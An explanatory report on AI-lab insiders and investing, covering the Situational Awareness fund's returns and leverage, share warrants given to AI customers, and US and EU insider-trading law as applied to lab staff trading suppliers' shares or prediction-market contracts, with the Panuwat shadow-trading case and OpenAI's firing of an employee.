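The RUM Group contract came with a warrant that lets the customer buy up to 50.8 million new shares, equal to about 18% of the Class A shares, for one cent each. Half of the warrant becomes usable in three steps, as the customer buys each third of the computing. The other half becomes usable in five steps if the customer signs further agreements, which Aslam calculates would have to exceed $34 billion.

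At the 11 September price, the first half of the warrant was worth $182 million and the whole warrant $364 million. The first half is in effect a 1.3% discount on the $13.7 billion contract. Companies have ordinary business reasons to give a discount in shares. The supplier saves cash, and the customer gets part of the increase in value that its order creates. Other companies do this too, such as the computer maker HPE, which gave Oracle a warrant for 4.16 million shares that vests as Oracle buys networking equipment.

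But a warrant gives the customer a financial interest in news that it controls. If the lab decides to expand the contract, each later step gives it about five million more shares, worth $36 million at the September price, and the announcement may raise the value of the shares it has already earned. The lab knows of the decision before other shareholders do. Its procurement staff may also favour the supplier for the value of the warrant as well as the quality of the service.

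The warrant is large for RUM Group and tiny for Anthropic, if Anthropic is the customer. On 12 September, the day before The Information's story, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow progress, possibly by limiting the computing used for training. Such limits could hurt companies that rent out computing. A stake worth at most $364 million would be less than 0.05% of the value of a lab valued at nearly $1 trillion, so it is unlikely to have much effect on what the lab says about AI policy. It is more likely to influence a small team negotiating with one supplier.

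### How knowledge gets around

People in AI share houses, go to the same parties and change jobs often, so a view of the field can spread between companies without a leak. Sholto Douglas, a technical lead at Anthropic, is a friend and former roommate of Aschenbrenner's and talked with him about the essay before or around the time it came out. Nothing in Goldman's account suggests that Douglas passed on anything confidential. Douglas thought the essay captured what many researchers already felt, and that Aschenbrenner was unusual in being willing to "really bet on the exponential".

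People can also pass on numbers this way. The alleged party remark about OpenAI's chip count, which Aschenbrenner and Wang both deny, would have been far more specific information. Aschenbrenner's representative said that he often discusses trends in AI computing using public information. Someone who overhears such a remark, or an investor who hears it third-hand, may be unable to tell a well-informed estimate from an internal figure.

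A researcher who changes jobs can leave every document behind and still remember which experiments failed, and the company can't take that knowledge back. According to a former employee, Aschenbrenner previewed parts of his argument in a talk to OpenAI's staff. He later presented it publicly in the essay and a four-hour podcast, so investors could learn it without any contact with a lab.

Investment funds also pay companies known as expert networks to find people with experience in an industry and arrange calls with them. A former lab engineer can explain how a cluster of AI chips works, why memory is a bottleneck, and which public benchmarks are worth following. But the call becomes dangerous if the client asks how many chips the engineer's old team has on order.

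Even silence can be informative. If a friend at a lab has complained about the chip shortage for months and suddenly stops, someone who knows them well might guess, without being told anything, that a large order is about to arrive.

### Putting small clues together

Analysts use the term "mosaic method" for combining public facts with minor private ones to reach a conclusion that no single fact would support. An investor guessing whether a lab will sign with a data-centre company might read planning applications, job advertisements and the company's accounts, then ask a former engineer whether the site would suit the lab's chips.

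Suppose the investor first puts the chance of a deal at 20%, or odds of one to four. Each of three clues is twice as likely to appear if a deal is coming as if it isn't. One clue raises the chance to 33%. All three multiply the odds by eight, to two to one, which is a chance of 67%. An investor could make a sensible bet at 67%, although no single clue would have persuaded anyone. The signed contract would be a different kind of information, because seeing it would raise the chance to nearly 100% at once.

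The arithmetic works only if the clues are independent. If three friends heard a rumour from the same person, the investor has one clue, not three, and should stop at 33%. Counting the same clue more than once is a serious risk in a field where so many people know each other.

An older case shows how hard it is to tell from a share price how investors learned something. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who argue that markets are usually good at gathering information, recall that lithium producers' shares rose 461% after the US announced its hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, while shares in producers of radioactive metals did not move. The government had not said that the bomb used lithium, but the economist Armen Alchian inferred it from the share prices and circulated a paper at the RAND Corporation, whose leadership suppressed it. Investors may have worked out the secret from chemistry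 and public facts, or someone may have leaked it, and the price would have risen either way.

A fund that uses the mosaic method has to check each piece of information before trading, since a single piece may itself be material nonpublic information. Dina reports that Situational Awareness's November letter listed Kimberly Summe, a new chief compliance officer, among 20 people who joined the fund in 2026. The details of how the fund gathers information are not public.

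### Did the fund know more than other investors?

The best argument that AI insiders have an advantage is that Aschenbrenner understood early what larger models would require, and so bought power and data-centre companies as well as the obvious chip makers. One investor in his fund, who runs a leading hedge fund, told Goldman that the team was "way more sophisticated on AI investing" than anyone else he spoke to in public markets. His stake may bias him, but he has the experience to make the comparison.

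Buying after DeepSeek's release in January 2025 was a good test of that understanding, because most investors were selling on the same public news, but it was only one trade. Goldman also heard that a major technology fund held off selling after an analyst reported, "Leopold says it's fine." If other investors followed him, his fund's success may have come from his reputation as well as his analysis.

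The essay weakens the claim that he had secret knowledge, because anyone could read its argument for free and buy shares in the same industries. The argument could still have value as an investment idea, since people can read a forecast and not believe it. But this suggests that any advantage he had came from believing the forecast more strongly than other readers did. Some of the fund's gains also had little to do with the labs. Understanding training runs would not have helped anyone predict the outside investments that raised the value of its Intel options.

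Aaron Brown, a former head of financial market research at AQR, argues in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning* (2026) that the size of the returns is weaker evidence than it looks. He imagines an AI portfolio that beats cash by an extraordinary 40% a year, with an annual volatility of 50%. The Kelly criterion gives an ideal leverage of 1.6. At that leverage, the fund would typically gain 17% in half a year. It would double in that time about once every three years, and a 439% gain would come less than once a century.

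We can also use Brown's assumptions to calculate how likely a fund that borrowed too much would be to get the same result. The table assumes that returns are lognormal, a standard simplification, and that the fund continually adjusts its borrowing to keep leverage constant.

| Annual return above cash, before leverage | Leverage | Typical result after six months | Chance of gaining 439% or more |
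|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | Gain of 17% | 1 in 280 |
| 40% | 4 | Loss of 18% | 1 in 11 |
| 0% | 4 | Loss of 63% | 1 in 35 |

A fund with no advantage and leverage of four would be eight times as likely to make 439% as a brilliant fund that borrowed sensibly. About three in a hundred funds with no advantage and that much leverage would do so, and newspapers would write about those three. Investors should therefore have asked how much Aschenbrenner's fund had borrowed before they credited his best half-year to skill. The fund's true leverage is uncertain, and these odds don't show that he was just lucky.

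The sector's rise also helps explain the result. South Korea's main share index, which includes the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, more than doubled in the year to 22 June 2026. A fund that put $100 of its own money and $300 of borrowed money into an investment that doubled would gain $400, or 400% before interest, without any skill at picking companies. By early August the index had lost about a third of its value.

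The events of July 2026 weaken the case that the fund had special foresight. Aschenbrenner had to sell most of its listed shares less than a week after he recommended buying. Even if he knew what labs planned to buy, he could not have predicted from that when other investors would lose confidence or when the banks would demand cash. Knab (2026), in *Damodaran on Situational Awareness*, reports a similar diagnosis by Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University. Damodaran argues that strong conviction, which investors usually admire, encourages the concentration and borrowing that can make a bad month ruinous.

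The collapse doesn't show that the companies were bad choices either. Citadel soon resold about 80% of the shares it had bought from the fund at a large profit, according to *Citadel sold 80% of Situational Awareness portfolio gathering huge profits* (Knab, 2026). Part of that profit came from the discount, which would have made money even if prices had stayed still. Citadel could get the discount without knowing anything about AI, because it had ready cash and the seller was in trouble.

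### What evidence would settle it

To separate skill from a rising market, an analyst would first compare the fund with a basket of similar AI suppliers. If the basket rises 10% in a month and the fund is leveraged four times, the sector and the borrowing explain a 40% gain. If the fund made 45%, the other five percentage points might reflect good choices. Albert Bridge Capital, an investment firm, argues on its blog that a manager who hedges away market and sector movements can show skill more clearly, because the remaining returns depend on individual companies. Situational Awareness did not hedge this way, since its bets against software companies were also a bet on AI.

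One good month, or even one good year, would prove little. Even under Brown's generous assumption of a 40% annual advantage and 50% volatility, it would take more than six years of returns for the average to reach two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. Extra leverage wouldn't reduce that time because it raises volatility along with the gains.

More separate bets would help, but the fund had 56% of its portfolio in two shares when prices fell, according to *Fondstjärnans ras blev en läxa i riskspridning* (Colliander, 2026), an article on the lessons for ordinary savers. Investments in two companies in the same industry may amount to little more than one separate bet.

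| Explanation | What the records would show | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Better results than similar companies with the same leverage, over many separate bets | Daily positions and borrowing, for several years |
| Luck | Most profit from a few large bets, with no advantage in later ones | Profit or loss on each position |
| Leverage | Gains and losses close to the sector's, multiplied by the borrowing | Daily loans and derivatives |
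| Inside knowledge | Repeated purchases just before unexpected announcements, more often in suppliers that signed deals than in similar ones that didn't | Dated trades, a history of the negotiations, and communications |

A quarterly 13F contains almost no information about when a fund traded. If a fund bought a supplier's shares in early August and sold them all by the end of September, after a contract announcement, its third-quarter filing would not list them. The SEC can obtain trading records, but suspicious timing would only be a reason to investigate further, because an investor who buys every plausible supplier will sometimes buy just before a contract by chance.

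The fund's next few years could provide a clearer test, because its listed shares will be easier to compare with an ordinary AI fund as long as it avoids loans and short positions. Aschenbrenner expects to resume shorting one day, however, and the large Anthropic stake would still have to be assessed separately. In his letter, he also makes predictions that outsiders can check, including that most of today's companies will lose their value on the way to superintelligence in 2028. A stock analyst posted the letter online, so his thesis is public again.

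### Do investors underestimate advanced AI?

If investors underestimate what AI will do, a researcher who expects more from it can profit without knowing any secrets. Chow and colleagues proposed using interest rates to test this, first in a forum post with data up to the end of 2022 and then in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). In the post, they thanked Aschenbrenner, among others, for conversations or comments, so the investment question interested him well before he started the fund.

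They argue that the prospect of advanced AI should push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, because AI could bring either very fast growth or human extinction. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. When people save less, borrowers must offer higher interest to attract money.

The basic formula is r = ρ + σg, where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (partly because they might not live to see it), σ is how much they care about keeping their consumption steady, and g is the growth rate. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% implies an interest rate of 3%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%.

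Nobody can be sure when that will happen, so Chow and colleagues also built a version with uncertain dates. It includes a 15% chance that advanced AI, once built, wipes out humanity.

| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in today's 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
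| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual 30-year rate in the US was 1.6% at the end of 2022. In the countries they studied, real rates had never exceeded 5%. They concluded that investors were giving very little weight to transformative AI within ten years. If investors were wrong, government bonds were badly mispriced.

Someone who thought investors were wrong could bet on rising rates by shorting long-term bonds. Bond prices fall when rates rise, and a bond's duration gives the approximate percentage fall for each percentage point. For a bond fund with a duration of 20 years, a three-point rise would mean a loss of roughly 60% for holders and a gain for short sellers. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, has said publicly that he was at one point betting against 30-year government bonds.

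Aschenbrenner's fund bet on suppliers' shares instead. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives a simple reason this might work: investors who expected AGI would pay more for what it needs and less for what it replaces. Chow and colleagues think share prices are harder to interpret, because higher interest rates reduce the present value of future profits. A dollar of profit due in ten years is worth 74 cents today at 3% interest, but only seven cents at 31%. A chip maker's future profits would have to be far larger to offset that.

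Critics of the bond argument doubt that traders plan so far ahead, and point out that banks and pension funds hold government bonds for regulatory reasons whatever they think of AI. Uncertainty can also make people save more, which pushes rates down. Timing is the hardest problem for an investor. A bet against bonds pays only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to enjoy the money, and someone might expect AGI in ten years but think that other investors will notice only in the ninth. Chow and colleagues reply that every bet against a market price depends on others eventually agreeing. This is true, but few other bets have a deadline after which money might no longer matter.

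*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". Growth can mean more of today's goods or entirely new ones. If AI will make it possible to buy an extra 50 healthy years in 2040, people may want to save for them, and interest rates could fall even as growth accelerates.

Later evidence is mixed. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measured US government bond yields around major model releases by five labs in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed down for at least 15 trading days. Bonds with a duration of 20 years would have gained about 2.4%, so anyone betting against them would have lost money. If the theory is right, the releases led investors to expect slower growth, or to think extinction and extreme abundance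 were less likely.

Given this result, bond investors may be paying attention to AI after all, though not in the way Aschenbrenner would expect. But there were only 15 release dates, and three fell between 3 November and 6 December 2023, close enough together for the same economic news to affect all of them. Yields also began to fall before the models came out. Andrews and Farboodi note that some outside experts had early access. Trading by people with advance knowledge could explain the early fall, but so could rumours or unrelated news, and average bond yields cannot show who was trading or why.

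## When is it illegal to trade on what one learned at an AI lab?

Under US law, trading on material nonpublic information is generally illegal only if the trader, or the person who passed it on, breached a duty by using or sharing it. A lab employee who buys a supplier's shares because of an unannounced order has probably broken the law, while one who buys them because AI is improving quickly has not. Many situations fall in between, and the leading case on trading another company's shares, *SEC v. Panuwat*, is before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, where most of the large US labs are based.

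### Whom does the trader deceive?

Judges developed most insider trading law from Rule 10b-5, a general ban on fraud that the SEC adopted in the 1940s. The rule, printed in eCFR's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*, covers "any device, scheme, or artifice to defraud" in connection with buying or selling any security, but it does not mention inside information. To win an insider trading case, the SEC therefore has to show that the trader deceived somebody by keeping quiet, and silence counts as deception only if the trader had a duty to disclose the information or not trade.

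Under the classical theory, insiders who trade their own company's shares on inside information deceive its shareholders. Law360's *Ex-Finance Pro At The Trade Desk Cops To Insider Trading* reports that a former employee of The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, admitted in November 2026 to trading on its confidential earnings. Prosecutors put his profit at more than $338,000. An Anthropic employee who sold Anthropic shares just before bad results came out would be in the same position. But the theory doesn't cover that employee's trades in the shares of a supplier such as Micron, because an Anthropic employee owes no duty to Micron's shareholders.

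The gap became obvious in 1980, when the Supreme Court overturned Vincent Chiarella's conviction. Chiarella worked for a printing firm, deduced the names of takeover targets from the documents he handled, and bought their shares. The Court ruled in his favor because he owed no duty to the people who sold to him.

Seventeen years later the Court accepted a second theory, misappropriation, which covers most of the cases the first one misses. Quimbee's *United States v. O'Hagan* describes James O'Hagan as a partner in a law firm whose client, Grand Metropolitan, was secretly planning to bid for the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and call options before the bid. He owed Pillsbury's shareholders no duty, but six justices agreed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997) that he had defrauded the source of the information by secretly using it for himself.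 A lab engineer who uses the lab's purchasing plans to buy a supplier's shares deceives the lab in the same way.

A person who tells the source of the information about a planned trade does not deceive that source, so if a lab knowingly allowed its staff to trade suppliers' shares, the SEC would have trouble proving misappropriation from the lab. A lab could also buy a supplier's shares before announcing its own order. The law firm Proskauer points out in *Court Upholds SEC's Victory in "Shadow Trading" Case* (2024) that a company using its own information does not breach an employee's duty, though a contract with the supplier may forbid the trade.

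Someone who passes on inside information (a tipper) can be liable for insider trading, and so can someone who receives it. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), a former officer of an insurance company had told the analyst Raymond Dirks that the company was a fraud. Dirks investigated and warned his clients, who sold their shares. The Supreme Court cleared him because his source had wanted to expose the fraud and got no personal benefit from talking. A recipient is liable only if the tipper breached a duty for personal benefit and the recipient knew or should have known it. A lab employee who warns a regulator that a model is dangerous is therefore unlikely to be liable as a tipper, even if the warning moves share prices.

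The benefit need not be money. In *Salman v. United States* (2016), an investment banker gave inside information to his brother, who shared it with Bassam Salman. The Court unanimously upheld Salman's conviction, reasoning that giving a relative information to trade on is like making the trade and giving the relative the profit.

### What the SEC must prove

In the Panuwat case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the tests for misappropriation in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2023). The right-hand column shows how they apply to an engineer who buys a supplier's shares before her lab announces a contract.

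| Element | Test | The engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Materiality | A reasonable investor would probably think the fact changed the "total mix" of information | Easy to show for a small supplier, hard for Nvidia |
| Nonpublic status | Nobody has published the fact widely, and trading has not already put it fully into the price | Usually easy until the announcement |
| Duty | The trader had a relationship of trust and confidence with the source | Her job and her confidentiality agreement |
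| Breach | The trader secretly used the information for personal benefit | The purchase, unless the lab knew and agreed |
| Knowledge | The trader knew what she was doing or was reckless | Emails, timing and her usual trading habits |

Information about a deal can be material before anyone signs. For mergers, courts weigh both the chance that the deal will happen and its importance to the company, and the same reasoning suits a computing contract. RUM Group's shares rose 13% after it disclosed its big contract in August 2026. An engineer who knew a week earlier that the deal was 60% likely could have expected a gain of about 8% from buying the shares, assuming they would not move without the deal. If the same contract, at the same odds, would raise a giant supplier's share price by only 0.5%, the expected gain would be 0.3%, which might not matter to a reasonable investor, though courts have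 no fixed threshold.

The order cites an earlier ruling that an insider's information can remain material and nonpublic even if it matches press reports, because the insider can tell that the reports are true. When The Information named Anthropic as RUM Group's customer, neither company confirmed it, so anyone at either company who knew whether the report was true would still have known more than the market did.

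Courts disagree about whether a trader must have used the inside information or only been aware of it. According to the order, judges within the Ninth Circuit have split on this. The SEC chose awareness in Rule 10b5-1 (eCFR, *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*). Someone who would have bought the shares anyway can still protect herself by adopting a written trading plan before she learns the inside information. If she is an engineer who is not a director or officer of the supplier, she must wait at least 30 days after adopting the plan before the first trade, and if she later changes the plan's timing or amounts, she must start again.

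In a civil case, the SEC can seek a penalty of up to three times the profit. Criminal prosecutors must prove wilful conduct beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison.

### SEC v. Panuwat

Matthew Panuwat was head of business development at Medivation, a company that made a prostate cancer drug. In spring 2016 the French drug maker Sanofi made an unwanted bid for Medivation, which began looking for a better buyer with Panuwat's help. Medivation kept the process secret and used code names inside the company, with "Van Gogh" for itself, "Seurat" for Sanofi and "Picasso" for Pfizer.

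At 12:19 p.m. on 18 August, Medivation's chief executive emailed Panuwat and 12 colleagues that Pfizer badly wanted to buy the company and hoped to finish the deal that weekend, and told them the price. At 12:26 Panuwat began buying call options on Incyte, another mid-sized cancer-drug company. By 12:59 he had bought 578 contracts for $116,905, about half his annual salary. He had bought options only twice before. All the options had exercise prices above Incyte's share price, and his orders made up 70% to 84% of the day's trading in each of the three types he bought.

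Pfizer's purchase of Medivation became public on 22 August, and Incyte's shares rose 7.7% that day. Panuwat roughly doubled his money on Incyte options, making $120,031. The options made his trade more conspicuous, but shares bought with the same money would have earned him only about $9,000 that day.

The SEC had to connect news about Medivation with Incyte's share price. The companies sold different drugs for different diseases and had no business relationship. But analysts had written that few cancer-drug companies of this size remained for large drug makers to buy, so a high price for Medivation would make Incyte look more valuable. Medivation's own bankers had listed Incyte as a comparable company. Panuwat replied that Incyte's price had moved by at least 7.7% in a day more than 400 times. At trial, an SEC economist testified that Incyte's rise on 22 August was too large to be a normal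 fluctuation.

The SEC also had to show that Panuwat owed Medivation a duty not to trade Incyte securities, and it offered three sources for that duty. The first was Medivation's insider trading policy, which covered "the securities of another publicly-traded company, including all significant collaborators, customers, partners ...". Panuwat argued that this list was complete and did not cover Incyte, but the judge thought that "including" introduced examples. The second was Panuwat's confidentiality agreement, which forbade him to use company secrets "except for the benefit of the Company". The third was the ordinary duty of employees not to exploit information their employer entrusts to them, which applies even without a written policy.

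According to Proskauer's account of the eight-day trial in April 2024, Panuwat testified that he would probably have made the same trades without the email. He said that a Goldman Sachs report had interested him in Incyte and that he wanted to reinvest earlier gains to reduce his taxes. He had not told investigators either of these things, and in a deposition he had said he could not remember why he bought the options. The jury found him liable after little more than two hours.

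In September 2024 the judge upheld the verdict and fined him $321,197, the maximum. The fine is three times $107,066, a lower figure for his profit that also appears in the court's order. The difference may arise because the penalty statute measures profit by the share price a reasonable time after the news. The fine left him about $200,000 worse off than if he had never traded, before legal costs. Freshfields' *Judge Upholds Jury Verdict in SEC’s First “Shadow Trading” Case* reports that the judge refused to bar him from running public companies and that the Justice Department brought no criminal charges.

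The SEC did not ask Panuwat to hand over the profit as well, but it can in other cases. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC can recover illegal profits without proving that investors lost money, as Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Unanimously Upholds SEC Disgorgement Powers in Sripetch v. SEC* (2026) explains. The ruling makes cases over trades in suppliers' shares easier for the SEC, because it is hard to identify an investor whom such a trade harmed.

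### The appeal, and why suppliers are different

Three Ninth Circuit judges heard Panuwat's appeal on 11 June 2026 and do not appear to have ruled by early December. Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) describes a hearing in which the judges seemed divided. Judge Lawrence VanDyke called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch" and thought the wording clearly favoured Panuwat. He also asked whether a general duty of loyalty could forbid a trade that the employer's written policy allowed. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen was more sceptical of the defence. She suggested the verdict could stand despite a faulty jury instruction if any evidence showed the companies competed.

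Akin thinks Panuwat's best realistic result is a new trial. If he loses, the Ninth Circuit will become the first federal appeals court to accept the shadow trading theory, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*. A coalition of business groups filed a brief urging the court not to discourage useful trading by confusing the law, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *SEC v. Panuwat* (2025).

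Their worry is reasonable, because almost any news about a large company is relevant to its competitors, and an employee cannot list every share that a secret might affect. But an AI lab and its supplier are a much easier case than Medivation and Incyte, because they are linked by a contract with a price rather than by an analyst's view that two companies are alike. And if the lab's policy names suppliers, as Medivation's did, an employee cannot use Panuwat's main argument. A ruling for Panuwat based on the wording of the policy would therefore still leave most lab employees who trade on unannounced orders at legal risk.

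### How common is shadow trading?

The term comes from *Shadow Trading* (Mehta, Reeb and Zhao, 2020), which looked for signs that insiders use their own company's secrets to profit from the shares of competitors and business partners. The study could not identify who was trading, so it measured unusual short selling, heavy option trading and imbalances between buy and sell orders, all of which can appear when some traders know more than others.

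Mehta and colleagues paired each company that was about to publish earnings with its listed competitors, customers and suppliers, using US data from 1997 to 2011. They left out cases in which the linked company, or another of its partners, published earnings within 30 days of that announcement, so that any early trading was more likely to concern the news they were studying. The earnings tests used between 1,129 and 5,228 observations.

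They found more signs of informed trading in the linked company before bigger news. An increase of one standard deviation in the size of earnings news went with 6.4% to 19.2% more informed trading, and the effects were smaller for mergers and new products. They estimated the profit from one episode at $139,400 to $678,000, while half the defendants in 465 SEC insider trading cases had made less than $60,000.

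Skilled analysts could produce the same pattern by predicting the news through lawful research. The study tested this by looking at the three months after famous prosecutions for ordinary insider trading. Informed trading in linked companies rose by 5.1% to 36.1%, while ordinary insider trading fell. A prosecution gives insiders who want to avoid attention a reason to change how they trade, but there is no obvious reason it would affect analysts doing lawful research.

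This is good evidence that some insiders moved their trading to linked companies, but weaker evidence for the study's conclusion that the practice is widespread, because market totals cannot show how many people took part. The study ended long before the AI boom and covered only listed companies, so it would have left out an unlisted lab even if the lab's orders mattered a great deal to a listed supplier.

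### Former staff, spouses and funds

People who leave a lab still may not trade on its secrets. Confidentiality agreements usually continue after the job ends, and general agency law bars former employees from exploiting confidential information for themselves. They may use their skills and general experience. For example, an engineer who has learned how to judge a data centre can use that knowledge when investing in any company, but may not trade on the lab's unpublished plan to rent a particular data centre.

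No fixed waiting period makes inside information safe to trade on. Information about orders and training results is often out of date within months, but plans can stay relevant for longer. If someone leaves a lab knowing that it plans to switch chip suppliers in two years, that plan may still be material 18 months later if it hasn't changed. A former employee may not be able to tell whether it has, so trading on it is unwise financially as well as legally risky.

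SEC Rule 10b5-2 (eCFR, *Duties of trust or confidence in misappropriation insider trading cases*) covers families and friends. Under the rule, a person who receives information owes a duty of confidence in at least three situations: when they have agreed to keep it confidential, when they and the source have a habit of sharing confidences and they know or should know to keep quiet, or when the source is their spouse, parent, child or sibling. A family member can escape the duty by showing that the family had no understanding that the information was confidential and no habit of keeping secrets.

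Suppose an engineer complains to her husband that she must work all weekend on a secret deal, and he buys the supplier's shares without telling her. He has misappropriated her information, but she may have done nothing wrong under securities law. If she told him so that he could buy, both could be liable for tipping. Unmarried partners, roommates and cousins are not on the list of relatives, but a habit of sharing confidences can create the same duty. In 2026 the SEC accused a retired trader of buying a drug company's shares on confidential information and tipping a friend. Law360's *Ex-Trader Accused Of Profiting From Cousin's Insider Info* identifies the alleged source as the trader's cousin.

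Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act also requires investment advisers, including hedge fund managers, to write, maintain and enforce policies reasonably designed to stop the firm and its staff from misusing material nonpublic information. An adviser can break this law without trading illegally. In 2020 the investment firm Ares Management agreed to pay $1 million over weak safeguards, although the SEC did not accuse it of insider trading.

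Large firms often separate the people who receive secrets from the people who trade. Rule 10b5-1 gives such a firm a defence if the person who made the investment decision didn't know the secret and the firm had reasonable policies to prevent misuse. This helps a bank with thousands of employees more than a small fund run by someone from an AI lab. If the fund's founder still knows something material about a supplier and also chooses the investments, the fund can't use this defence and has to stop trading that supplier's shares until the information is public or out of date.

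### European law

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation forbids people to trade on inside information, which it defines as precise, nonpublic information that relates directly or indirectly to a company or its securities and would probably have a significant effect on the price of those securities. The ban covers people who get the information through their work. It also covers anyone else who knows, or ought to know, that it is inside information, whether or not they owe the source a duty.

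This removes much of the argument in the Panuwat case. A European court would not need to interpret Medivation's trading policy, though it would still have to decide whether the news about Medivation was precise enough and mattered enough to Incyte's share price. An employer's permission would not make the trade legal either. A lab that bought a European supplier's shares before announcing an order from that supplier would probably break the regulation, even though the secret was its own.

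The regulation applies to shares traded on EU markets wherever the trader lives, so an engineer in San Francisco who buys ASML shares on the Amsterdam exchange must obey it. It does not stop anyone from predicting an order from public facts and trading on the prediction.

### Five invented cases

Suppose Maya, an engineer, knows that her lab is about to order $5 billion of chips from a small listed designer, and she buys the designer's shares before the contract is signed. This is probably illegal, because she has secretly used her employer's information and the order would transform the designer's business. The case against her would be weaker if the order had been less likely when she bought. If the two sides had only had a first meeting, for example, a court might find the information too speculative. A later collapse in the talks would not make the trade legal, even if she lost money.

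Daniel's lab has found a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing power, and he shorts a large chip maker. He has almost certainly breached his duty to the lab, but the SEC might struggle to prove that the result was material to that chip maker, because cheaper training could either raise or reduce demand for chips. The SEC could point out that Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day after DeepSeek's release in January 2025. Daniel's trade could well be illegal, but this is much less certain than in Maya's case.

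A year after leaving a lab, Priya buys shares in power companies because she believes AI will need far more electricity than investors expect. This is legal, because her general expertise is hers to use and thousands of people share her opinion. She would find it harder to prove that she had nothing more specific in mind. If she bought shares in only one small power company, two weeks before her old lab signed a contract with it, investigators would want to see her messages to former colleagues.

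At a party, Tom overhears a lab manager telling someone about a large memory order, and he buys Micron shares the next morning. In the US this is probably legal, because Tom owes nobody a duty and the manager did not mean to benefit him. In 1984 a federal court in Oklahoma cleared the football coach Barry Switzer on similar grounds, after he bought shares based on a conversation he overheard between an executive and his wife at a track meet. Tom's trade is more likely to be illegal if he and the manager are close friends who regularly trust each other with secrets, or if she spoke loudly for his benefit. If he bought ASML shares in Amsterdam after overhearing a similar remark, he would probably break EU law, because he should have realised it was inside information.

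Elena works for an outside organisation that tests a lab's models for safety before release. She finds that a new model can do most of what a listed tax-software company sells, and she shorts the company's shares. This is probably illegal if the test agreement restricts her use of the results. The exact wording could matter, since she does not work for the lab. In 2009 a federal judge in Texas dismissed the SEC's case against the investor Mark Cuban, ruling that a promise to keep information secret did not include a promise not to trade on it. An appeals court revived the case without settling that question, and a jury later cleared him. Rule 10b5-2 treats a promise of confidentiality as enough, but a lab can avoid the argument by requiring evaluators to promise not to trade. Elena's own employer may also have entrusted her with the results, which would give the SEC another basis for a case.

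### Has anyone been caught?

No regulator appears to have publicly accused anyone of using an AI lab's secrets to trade a supplier's shares, though a small settlement could have gone unnoticed. As of November 2026, the SEC had announced no charges from its inquiry into Situational Awareness's trading. US authorities have accused a Google employee of insider trading on prediction markets, but they did so under commodities law, as Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* notes.

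The closest older example comes from electronics. Mehta and colleagues note that in 2011 the SEC sued employees of the manufacturer Flextronics for leaking information about business partners' component orders. In a related case, managers at other companies leaked information about their business partners to Primary Global Research, a firm that sold such information to clients. An AI lab's chip orders would be the same sort of information, so the law's novelty alone doesn't explain the lack of AI cases.

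Such trading is hard to detect because investigators usually start with the company that made the announcement and look for people connected to it who traded beforehand. When a supplier announces a contract, investigators would also have to check the customer's staff, their families and the outside firms that worked on the deal. RUM Group's filing did not name the customer, though the SEC can demand the name if it has a reason to ask.

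AI suppliers' shares also move a lot without any secret news, and thousands of people buy them every day for ordinary reasons. A researcher who bought $20,000 of Broadcom shares before an announcement would be very hard to spot. Panuwat stood out because his orders dominated a small options market, he rarely bought options, and his employer had a record of the email. Someone who bought shares over several weeks would leave much weaker evidence.

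The SEC can also take years to bring a case. It sued Panuwat on 17 August 2021, one day short of five years after his first purchase and just inside the time limit for seeking a penalty. It could bring a case in 2031 over a trade made in the summer of 2026.

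## What do the prediction-market cases show about trading by lab staff?

OpenAI says it dismissed an employee for using its confidential information to bet on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Analysts have flagged dozens of other well-timed bets on OpenAI's products, but nobody has shown publicly who placed them. US prosecutors have charged a Google engineer and a soldier over bets on other subjects, and both cases depend partly on whether the law covers such bets.

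A typical prediction-market contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 20 cents means traders put the chance at about 20%. Someone who knows that a lab will release a model this week can buy at 20 cents and soon collect $1, a gain of 400%. An engineer who trades on knowledge of a computing order has a harder task, because she must also guess how the supplier's shares will react.

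### The OpenAI dismissal

Wired broke the news in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee over prediction-market trades, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces much of the article. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, had told staff in a message that the employee "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)". Wired called it the first confirmed case of a large technology company firing someone over such trades.

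OpenAI did not name the employee or say which events the person bet on, how much money was at stake, or whether the bets won. The finding comes from an internal investigation, and the employee's account is not public. Still, OpenAI could check what the person had access to, so its conclusion is much better evidence than an outsider's analysis of betting patterns.

A spokesperson said that OpenAI's policies forbid employees to use its confidential information "for personal gain, including in prediction markets". Prediction markets are only an example, so buying a supplier's shares because of an unannounced order would break the same rule. But the rule as quoted doesn't forbid staff to bet on OpenAI without using confidential information. To enforce it, the company has to work out what an employee knew when placing a bet, which is harder than establishing that they placed one.

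### What a public ledger shows

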